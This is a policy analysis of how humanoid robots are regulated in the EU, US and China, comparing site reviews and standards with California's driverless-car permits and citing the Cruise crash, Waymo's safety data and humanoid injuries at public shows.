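The Regulation changes little on paper for the factory, but a different firm now signs the declaration of conformity for the finished machine. For a robot arm, the integrator usually signs. A humanoid's maker can sign because the robot arrives with hands and software for the jobs the maker foresees. Unlike the integrator, the maker has probably not seen the building where the robot will work.

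If the factory connects the humanoid to a press and a conveyor so that they work as a unit, the combination is a new machine. A factory that does this for its own use becomes the manufacturer of that machine and has to assess how the parts interact, so the integrator's work is required again. It probably isn't required if the robot just walks up to the line and lifts baskets off it, as a worker would, even though the robot could trap a person against the press in either case.

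The Regulation may not apply to the family's robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and the recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A laundry-folding robot with Wi-Fi could fit that description.

There are good arguments against excluding it. The Regulation is meant to protect consumers as well as workers, and a person-sized machine that could fall on a child is very different from a washing machine. A model the company also sells to factories isn't intended only for domestic use. But the Regulation doesn't define a household appliance, and a company that sold only to homes would have a stronger case for the exclusion.

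If the exclusion applied, the manufacturer would no longer have to follow the limits on tasks and movement or the rules on detecting people and pets, or have its learned safety systems checked by an outside body. Radio equipment law also requires a product to be safe, but in much more general terms, and it lets the manufacturer assess safety alone. The family would then have fewer specific protections than the factory, and nobody inspects the home.

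### Changes after delivery

A substantial modification can turn the person who makes it into the manufacturer. The change, whether physical or digital, has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

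Anyone who makes such a change professionally must repeat the conformity assessment for the affected machine. Suppose the factory removes the barrier around an older humanoid and connects a scanner to the robot's stop circuit. If the original manufacturer hadn't planned for this, the factory probably now counts as the manufacturer.

If the factory only moves the robot to a narrower aisle with a blind corner, it hasn't modified the machine, however much the move increases the risk. The rule applies to changes in the product, so it doesn't cover many of the changes in the surroundings that matter for a site review.

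Software updates are harder to classify. An update that the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification, but the original risk assessment should already have covered it. A manufacturer might therefore claim to have foreseen "new household skills" in general. But if it considered only laundry and later releases an update that lets the robot carry hot pans, it never assessed the new hazard. A sensible reading is that an update counts as foreseen only if the assessment covered its risks, though the text isn't explicit about this.

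The rule on modifications doesn't help much when a family coaches its robot to use an air fryer. A non-professional who modifies their own machine doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties, and a spoken instruction may not count as a modification. The limit on tasks offers better protection because it applies before the robot starts. But it binds the manufacturer only if the robot counts as self-evolving, so it also depends on how the dispute over frozen networks is resolved.

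### A law that applies before its standards

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that checked five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots, including ISO 25785-1 for balancing industrial robots and the new edition of ISO 13482 for service robots. ISO had published none of them when the guide was written. Even after ISO publishes a standard, a manufacturer can presume that it meets the law only if the EU has also listed the European version.

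In its January 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most urgent updates to existing standards. The deadline is 20 January 2034 for types of product that existing harmonised standards don't address. Walking robots probably belong in this second group, so their standards could meet the deadline and still arrive seven years after the law starts to apply.

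The official list of standards was late as well. The first list under the new Regulation had not yet been published in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. In mid-2026, IBF Solutions expected the list before the end of the year and expected it to include most of the standards that count under the old directive. That would help makers of conventional arms and guards much more than makers of humanoids.

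A manufacturer can still sell a humanoid without a matching standard, because following standards is voluntary. The manufacturer has to show in the technical file how the robot meets each of the Regulation's requirements. It can use listed standards for the parts they cover, such as emergency stops. It can also cite the draft of ISO 25785-1 as evidence of good practice, though this doesn't give it the legal presumption of conformity.

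For the risk of falling, a convincing file would need tests on slopes and wet floors, with full and shifting loads, and with a stop mid-step. It would also need to explain why the remaining rate of falls is acceptable. Without a standard, the manufacturer chooses both the tests and the pass mark. If a learned balance controller needs assessment by a notified body, that body also has to choose tests and a pass mark, and another body might choose differently.

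The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable, and no suitable standard is expected soon. The deadline is in 2034, so the Commission could wait a long time before a missed deadline allows it to act. In 2026, lawmakers were negotiating changes to the rules on common specifications (Council of the EU, 2026).

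If there is no standard for bandsaws, a notified body must assess them, because they are listed in Annex I. Humanoids aren't listed, so their manufacturers still do the assessment themselves, with less guidance.

### The AI Act's later date

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due in August 2027 to add requirements for AI safety systems in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026, so the Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

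The Machinery Regulation's own starting date stays the same. For about 18 months, notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety systems without detailed legal requirements for things such as training data. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act if the EU has listed any that fit.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. Putting all the rules for a robot in one law should make them easier to follow, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These rules matter most for homes, where no employer records accidents.

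A household robot that falls outside the Machinery Regulation might not be subject to these requirements either. The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment, but a safety system in such a product generally counts as high-risk only if the law requires an outside assessment of the product. Radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, so a home robot's safety system may not count as high-risk.

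### Employers must assess the workplace anyway

In European workplaces, the law still requires employers to do much of the site review, whatever the manufacturer does. Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's framework law on safety at work, has required employers since the early 1990s to assess the risks to their workers, including those from the equipment they choose. They must keep a record of the assessment and consult workers about new technology. These duties apply even to equipment that arrives ready to use.

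Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment, is more specific. Employers must consider the conditions and hazards of their own workplace when they choose equipment, and they must have traffic rules for equipment that moves around. They must also keep people on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates or, if the work requires people there, protect them from injury. The Machinery Regulation allows such rules, since it lets member states protect people when machines are installed and used.

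This is a strong argument against saying the check has disappeared. An employer who carried out these duties properly would walk the humanoid's route and find the blind corner, the wet patch and the place where it could pin someone against the press. Employers still have a duty to check the workplace, and have lost only the building work that used to prompt them to do it.

The law ties some checks to installation. If the safety of work equipment depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it after installation and before first use, and again at each new site. This plainly covers a fenced robot arm. If a humanoid can start work once it is unpacked, an employer could argue that nothing was installed, so no inspection is needed. A labour inspector might reply that the humanoid's safety depends on the floor and the corners, as an arm's depends on its bolts. The employer must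 assess the risks in either case, but a missing inspection report is easier to notice than a weak risk assessment.

The employer also needs information that an integrator used to measure on site, such as how far away the robot detects a crouching person. Without good figures from the manufacturer, even a careful employer can only guess how wide the aisle should be.

Families have no such duty under these directives. The framework directive excludes domestic servants from its definition of a worker, so a family that hires a nanny still doesn't have the duty. But an agency that sends a carer to the grandmother's home is an employer, and has to consider the risks the carer faces there. In some homes, the first trained person to assess the robot may come from a care agency.

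### The United States

The United States has no federal workplace safety regulation specifically for robots. OSHA relies on its general rules on machines and on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Federal law has no general counterpart to the European duty to record a risk assessment.

To use the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. This is fairly easy for a robot arm, after decades of accidents and standards. For a falling humanoid, it would be easier if a published standard described the hazard and the remedy, so a delay to ISO 25785-1 also matters in America. Until that standard is published, a manufacturer's own warnings could serve as evidence. California goes further than federal law and requires employers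 to look for hazards when they introduce equipment that creates a new one.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the main US federal agency for robots in homes. It doesn't approve most products before they go on sale. Companies must report dangerous defects, usually within 24 hours of learning about them, and the agency can seek a recall. It can also set binding standards, but it must rely on a voluntary standard instead if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. The government will probably not check an American family's NEO before something goes wrong.

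For a machine outside Annex I, European authorities also act mainly after the sale. They can order a recall of a machine that turns out to be dangerous, even if it meets all the requirements. The main difference is that in Europe the manufacturer must already have a documented risk assessment to show them.

### China

China is moving fastest on standards specifically for humanoids. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), in August the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. They would cover terminology, testing, the grading of robots' abilities, safety and ethics. The draft also proposes unique identifiers for robots, which could help investigators trace a dangerous model after an accident.

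The government has approved six national standards this year, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The perception standard is recommended, not mandatory. It covers how well robots detect their surroundings and is meant to make products easier to compare. Manufacturers such as Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped write it.

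Such a standard could help a buyer compare how well two robots detect obstacles, which European buyers often can't do. But assessing a particular workplace or home is not one of the six subjects. The plan's proposals for industrial use cover robots in "structured and semi-structured" environments, and Xinhua doesn't mention homes. The programme is also a way to expand the industry, since the government wants to be able to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand. A large number of standards is therefore weak evidence that the safety rules are strict.

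### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary safety frameworks led by industry over binding regulation. She wants them to build on work already under way at ISO, ASTM and the US standards institute NIST. Agility would benefit from rules that it helps to write, but whether its argument is sound doesn't depend on its motives.

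Humanoid makers have most of the practical experience, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules now would probably get some of them wrong. The EU regulation's anchorage requirement, for example, makes sense for a tall cabinet but not for a walking robot. A committee can also revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

Voluntary standards work best when the buyer can insist on them. GXO or Toyota can write a standard into the contract, send engineers to watch the tests and refuse delivery. A family can't, and the toddler who might be hurt never agreed to the purchase. Binding rules protect the family, and they also protect a careful manufacturer from losing sales to a rival that skips the tests and sells a cheaper robot sooner.

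The Machinery Regulation combines the two approaches. The law sets the result a manufacturer must achieve, and industry committees work out the tests. This division of work is reasonable as long as the tests exist and someone outside the company checks the results for the riskiest products. Neither condition is reliably met yet for humanoids.

The Commission could fix the second problem without new legislation. It can add a category to Part A of Annex I if the products carry a serious potential risk and have no harmonised standards, or if the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Robots that can fall on people seem to meet both descriptions. The Commission must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and hardly any humanoids have worked near people for that long. Waiting for that data would be a mistake, because robots would have to injure people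 first.

Adding humanoids to Part A would require an outside body to examine each model, but not each site. It would not help a family whose robot counts as a household appliance, so the EU also needs to decide whether home humanoids fall into that category before they go on sale there in large numbers.

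## Driverless cars and humanoids in public places: operating permits compared

Driverless cars, like humanoids, work in places that nobody has altered for them. No inspector can check every street junction every day. California regulates these cars with permits, which partly replace a site review.

### How California permits a driverless car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use the roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers as taxis. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), they tighten the requirements on permits, safety evidence and reporting but do not change the commission's requirements. Some provisions took effect at once and others in stages (California DMV,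 *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

For an ordinary car, the company

1. declares an operating area, which engineers call the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive itself;
2. tests the car with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles;
3. tests it with nobody at the wheel for at least another 50,000 miles;
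4. applies to deploy it to the public.

*California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the order of the stages. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that applicants must submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate it.

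Declaring an operating area replaces the integrator's checks of layout and surroundings. The company is responsible for a category of place instead of a single address. If it excludes snow, it doesn't have to prove that the car can drive in snow, but the car must stay off the road when it snows. In practice, the company also does a kind of site review. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, sends out cars with human drivers to map a city before it offers rides there.

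Test mileage is weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence only that it crashes no more than about once in 16,700 miles. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and police record about six million crashes, or one every 530,000 miles. A company could therefore meet the distance requirement with a car that crashes at 30 times that rate. The minimum distance excludes very unsafe cars, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

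Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes "emergency geofencing messages", which officials can send to order operating cars out of an area, such as around a fire. People who drive the cars remotely need a permit, and remote assistants, who help without driving, need an ordinary driving licence. The European and American rules for household robots require no comparable licence for an operator who steers NEO around a home.

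Police can now also cite a driverless car for breaking traffic law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched one make an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it because it had no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A citation gives the regulator a record of bad driving that didn't end in a crash.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The best-known guide to writing one for driverless cars is UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020. It lists the subjects the argument should cover but sets no pass mark and requires no particular test.

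Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for anyone on a pedestrian crossing at night. It would have to show separately that the car detects the person, predicts that they will step out, and brakes in time. Each part needs evidence, such as trials with dummies in dark clothing, braking measurements on wet roads and a survey of how well the crossings are lit. A reviewer can challenge any part. For example, if the dummies were all adult-sized, the evidence doesn't yet support the claim for children.

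UL 4600 also calls for an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the safety case, and for measurements after deployment that show when a claim in the case no longer holds. If cars start braking late at crossings, the company should review the case even if they haven't hit anyone. For a humanoid, such monitoring could replace the integrator's check on changes.

The company chooses its own safety claims. This is a weakness because an assessor can find a flaw in a written argument more easily than a hazard nobody thought of.

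### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had permits from both California agencies and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco day and night. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped.

Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after most collisions so that it wouldn't block traffic. It therefore set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

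Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, as is cutting the power to a robot arm, but either can cause serious harm in the wrong situation. A safety case might have revealed this hazard if somebody had asked what evidence the car needs, after a collision, that nobody is trapped beneath it.

The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to the department, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

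Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. In both accounts, the regulator did not learn about the dragging, the most important fact, from Cruise.

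In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

The permit system had mixed results in this case. The DMV could stop the service without first winning a lawsuit, and it did so 11 days after it received the full footage. But the permits hadn't prevented a dangerous response to a foreseeable kind of accident. The suspension also depended on cameras that recorded the event and on a second agency that had learned what happened. If the woman had been dragged across a private car park with no other agency involved, the suspension might have come much later.

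After an accident in a living room, a humanoid maker would be in a similar position to Cruise. The maker would probably hold the only video, and the family might not know what to ask for.

### Waymo's safety figures

The best evidence that driverless cars can be safe is about Waymo's cars, though Waymo's own researchers produced much of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The human baseline comes from police crash records for ordinary streets, adjusted for where Waymo drives and for unreported injury crashes.

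Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a later Waymo update covering 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

These effects are large, and outsiders can check part of the calculation. A federal order has required companies to report driverless crashes since 2021, and the government publishes the reports, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

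Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has objected that the record is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record with no deaths could partly be luck. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it matched human drivers.

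Another objection is that the human average used as a baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a stricter comparison, although the average is reasonable for estimating the effect on a whole city.

Averages can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A crash rate wouldn't reveal that fault until a car hit a child. Regulators therefore need reports of rule-breaking as well as crash counts.

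### The freeway order of November 2026

Despite Waymo's good results on city streets, the California DMV barred its cars from state freeways on 17 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which the robotaxis had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo pointed to recent encounters with such zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

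Construction zones show the limits of a declared operating area. A freeway stays on the company's list even after a crew closes a lane overnight, moves the markings and puts people on foot where there are normally none. A warehouse humanoid faces the same problem when someone stacks pallets beside its route.

The order also improves on the response to Cruise in one respect, because the DMV could remove a single type of road from the operating area instead of ending the whole service. A regulator that can make small corrections may act sooner, since each one disrupts the company and its passengers less.

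### Delivery robots on pavements

Small delivery robots fall between driverless cars and humanoids. They move among pedestrians, and some cities decide where they may go. San Francisco passed an unusually strict ordinance in 2017. It allowed no more than three robots per company and nine citywide, limited them to 3 mph and required a human operator nearby. It also confined testing to industrial areas with few pedestrians.

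The city had in effect done part of a site review itself by considering which pavements were busy and how many robots they could take. A robot's manufacturer has little reason to consider its competitors' machines in this way. However, hardly anyone could run a useful service under the city's limits.

Pennsylvania's 2020 state law is much more permissive than San Francisco's rules. It allows delivery robots that weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) empty to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. At that speed, a robot has 16 times the kinetic energy it would have at San Francisco's speed limit. A robot at the maximum empty weight would have about 3,600 J, more than six times the energy of a NEO at top speed.

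An incident in Pittsburgh in 2019 shows why somebody should check the route. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot stopped on the sloping kerb she needed to get back onto the pavement. Stopping is normally the safe thing for a robot to do, but here it left her in the road as the traffic light changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial.

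No limit on contact force would have helped Ackerman, but a person who had walked the route with wheelchair users in mind might have marked the kerb as a place where the robot must never wait.

### Humanoids move into shops and shows

Many more humanoids are entering public places than homes. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Shops, theme parks and other public venues were the main source of growth, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

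In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of new humanoids went to entertainment, commercial shows, research, education and data collection, and about 19% to guiding visitors or shoppers (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. Most new humanoids were therefore going to places other than the factories that current work on industrial standards addresses, though some of those places, such as laboratories, are closed to the public.

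The shipment totals are approximate. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The robots shipped are also not necessarily working among people. IDC puts about 78% of the first-half total in China, so the public accidents there are worth studying closely.

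### The kick in Urumqi

In June 2026, a humanoid giving a martial arts show at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. There was no solid barrier and many children were watching from close by, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), a report in The Asia Business Daily, describes a robot kicking a kindergarten boy who had leaned towards it. Chinese media identified the robot as a G1, a small humanoid made by Unitree. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt. According to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), an item from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, his parents said that staff were controlling the robot and offered no help afterwards.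 That claim needs better confirmation.

Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N, which is probably too low for a fast kick. If the moving part of the leg weighs 3 kg, the boy's trunk counts as 10 kg and his abdomen is as stiff as the adult value in ISO/TS 15066, 10 N/mm, the contact model gives 100 N when the foot moves at only 0.66 m/s. At 3 m/s, the force would be about 460 N, twice the specification's limit for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen. The masses and the faster speed are guesses, and the model is crude for such a deep blow, but a spinning kick in a martial arts show is probably faster than walking pace.

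None of these accounts names anyone who assessed the show beforehand. An assessment would have been easy compared with the earlier cases, because the robot performed a programmed routine in one spot. Suppose its foot reaches 0.7 m, it drifts up to 1 m during the routine, a steward takes 1 s to notice a child and press stop, and the robot takes another 0.5 s to stop. A child walking forward at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time, so the audience would have to stand about 4.1 m away. Robot shows are among the few new uses of humanoids where a factory-style fence still works well, and a solid barrier that children can't get past would let the audience stand less than half as far away.

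### Other injuries at shows

中国新闻周刊 also reports that in February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had soft-tissue bruising. The plaza had no physical barrier either.

The other accident happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, where a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum's operator had stationed a worker there who was still in training. The family repeatedly asked for the worker's qualifications and training records but received none.

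*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that the girl was visiting with her kindergarten while staff were rehearsing a show that hadn't opened. The staff misjudged the safe distance. The museum opened its humanoid exhibit a month later, and the case drew wide attention only in August 2026, when the operator settled with the family. The museum said it would review its safety risks, and the shows continued.

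Rehearsing with a robot in a public venue is the equivalent of commissioning a robot cell, when the integrator keeps visitors out. During the rehearsal in Xiangyang, however, a kindergarten class was in the building.

The nine-month delay matters too. If Xiangyang's operator had been required to report the kick to a body that warned other venues, the staff in Chengdu and Urumqi might have put up barriers. Without a warning, each venue has to learn of the danger from its own accident, though a warning doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it.

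### Which rules applied to the shows

A manager at another Chinese amusement park, speaking under a pseudonym, told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry has no uniform standard, so operators don't know what they have to do to comply. Common precautions, all voluntary, are a stage, a cordon, a steward and age or height limits for children who interact with the robot. The manager said anyone who could afford a robot could go into business. One leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2025, and some newer models cost less than a tenth of that.

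In China, regulations from 2007 require a police permit for public events expected to draw at least 1,000 people, but they exempt the ordinary activities of parks and entertainment venues, which probably include robot shows. The organiser of a larger event would need a safety plan for the crowd, which isn't the same as an assessment of the robot.

The rules for rides at the same park are much stricter. China treats a ride as special equipment if it carries passengers at 2 m/s or faster, or at least 2 m above the ground. The operator must then register it and have it inspected regularly. The robot in Urumqi carried nobody, so these rules did not apply to it, even though its foot may have been moving faster than 2 m/s.

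Venue operators have a general duty under Chinese civil law to protect visitors. This duty helps an injured child's family claim compensation, but it doesn't provide for an inspection of the stage before the show. Experts cited by 中国新闻周刊 want rules on which venues humanoids may enter, safety assessments and accident reporting. They also want common training standards for robot operators and clear rules on liability when a venue rents a robot, since its owner, the venue operator and the person with the remote control may be from different firms.

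### Futurist on Fifth Avenue

On 3 December 2026, a full-sized humanoid called Futurist walked down Fifth Avenue in New York through lunchtime crowds. *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, an AFP story in Japan Today, reports that it didn't bump into anyone. The robot costs $89,000, and its maker, which belongs to the electric car company Faraday Future, has sold about a dozen full-sized robots. The company is pitching it first as a help for parents, then as a host in hotels and restaurants.

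The robot had already appeared among pedestrians in Manhattan in October, as shown in CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets*. That month in Brooklyn Bridge Park, a person controlled it remotely while the developers collected data for future uses, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). AFP's story doesn't identify who was controlling it on Fifth Avenue or mention a permit.

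It is unclear whether a permit was needed. New York's traffic law bans motor vehicles from pavements, and in 2019 the city ordered FedEx to remove its wheeled delivery robots after they appeared on the streets. But the law defines a vehicle as a device that can carry or draw people or goods, which plainly covers a delivery robot but may not cover a humanoid that waves and poses for photographs. The city also licenses some promotional events on its streets, mainly to manage the space and the crowds.

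The federal duty to report driverless crashes applies to motor vehicles, so it probably wouldn't have applied if Futurist had fallen on someone. Because the company sells the robot to families, it might have had to report a dangerous defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But a fall caused by a shove from the crowd or an operator's mistake wouldn't necessarily involve a defect.

One uneventful walk is weak evidence that a robot is safe. At 1 m/s, a robot takes a little under half an hour to walk a mile. California would require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a driverless car before testing it without a safety driver.

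### How far the comparison holds

Permits for driverless cars rely on things that already existed for human drivers, and humanoids lack most of them.

| What the permits rely on | Roads | Shops and shows | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Traffic law | The venue's own rules | The family's habits |
| Someone who can refuse or suspend | The DMV | Usually the venue's owner | Before delivery, only the maker and the buyer |
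| A measure of use | Miles driven | Operating hours, if anyone records them | Operating hours, which the maker holds |
| A comparison with people | Human crash rates | No established figure | No established figure |

The gap in the last row, the lack of a human injury rate for comparison, may be the hardest to fill. Kusano and colleagues could compare the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers because police have counted crashes for decades. Nobody has similar data on how often shop assistants knock over customers, or how often relatives carrying soup scald a toddler. Without such data, a regulator has to choose an acceptable injury rate directly, which is a more political decision than requiring a machine to beat the average driver.

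A driverless car's behaviour is also easier to judge than a humanoid's because traffic rules apply to it. A car breaks these rules if it passes a stopped school bus, even if it hits nobody. No rule prohibits a humanoid from walking between an older woman and her chair, although she may fall as a result.

Operating permits like those for driverless cars would suit shops and shows better than homes, because a venue has an owner who can refuse the robot, staff who can see what it is doing and, usually, an insurer. A city could require a short assessment for each location, a barrier for acrobatic routines and a report of every injury. These requirements would be cheap, and the accidents in Urumqi, Chengdu and Xiangyang suggest they would prevent some harm.

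A permit for each home would be harder to justify. If an inspection took three hours with travel, at $80 an hour, inspecting 10,000 homes would cost $2.4 million, a little more than 1% of what the families would pay for 10,000 NEOs. Cost alone is no reason to skip a first visit, but repeating it after every monthly update would cost about $29 million a year.

Privacy is the stronger objection. An inspector would learn who lives in the house, who is frail and what medicines are on the bedside table. Automatic reporting could be worse if it sent video from a child's bedroom to a public body. Many families would reasonably refuse, and the rule wouldn't make homes safer if most people evaded it.

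Licensing the fleet would be a better use of the road model. The manufacturer would declare an operating area, for example homes without stairs or children under five, and justify it in a safety case. It would start with 100 homes and could expand to 1,000 only after an outside body had reviewed the injuries, near misses and operating hours. Reports could leave out names and addresses, and investigators could view video only after a serious injury and under legal safeguards.

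The regulator would also need the power to switch off one ability across the fleet, as the DMV did with freeway driving. If three robots spilled hot food near children, it could order the maker to stop the whole fleet from carrying hot food while still letting the robots fold laundry. The Cruise case suggests that hospitals and families should also be able to report injuries directly to the regulator, so that it doesn't depend on the company to learn what happened.
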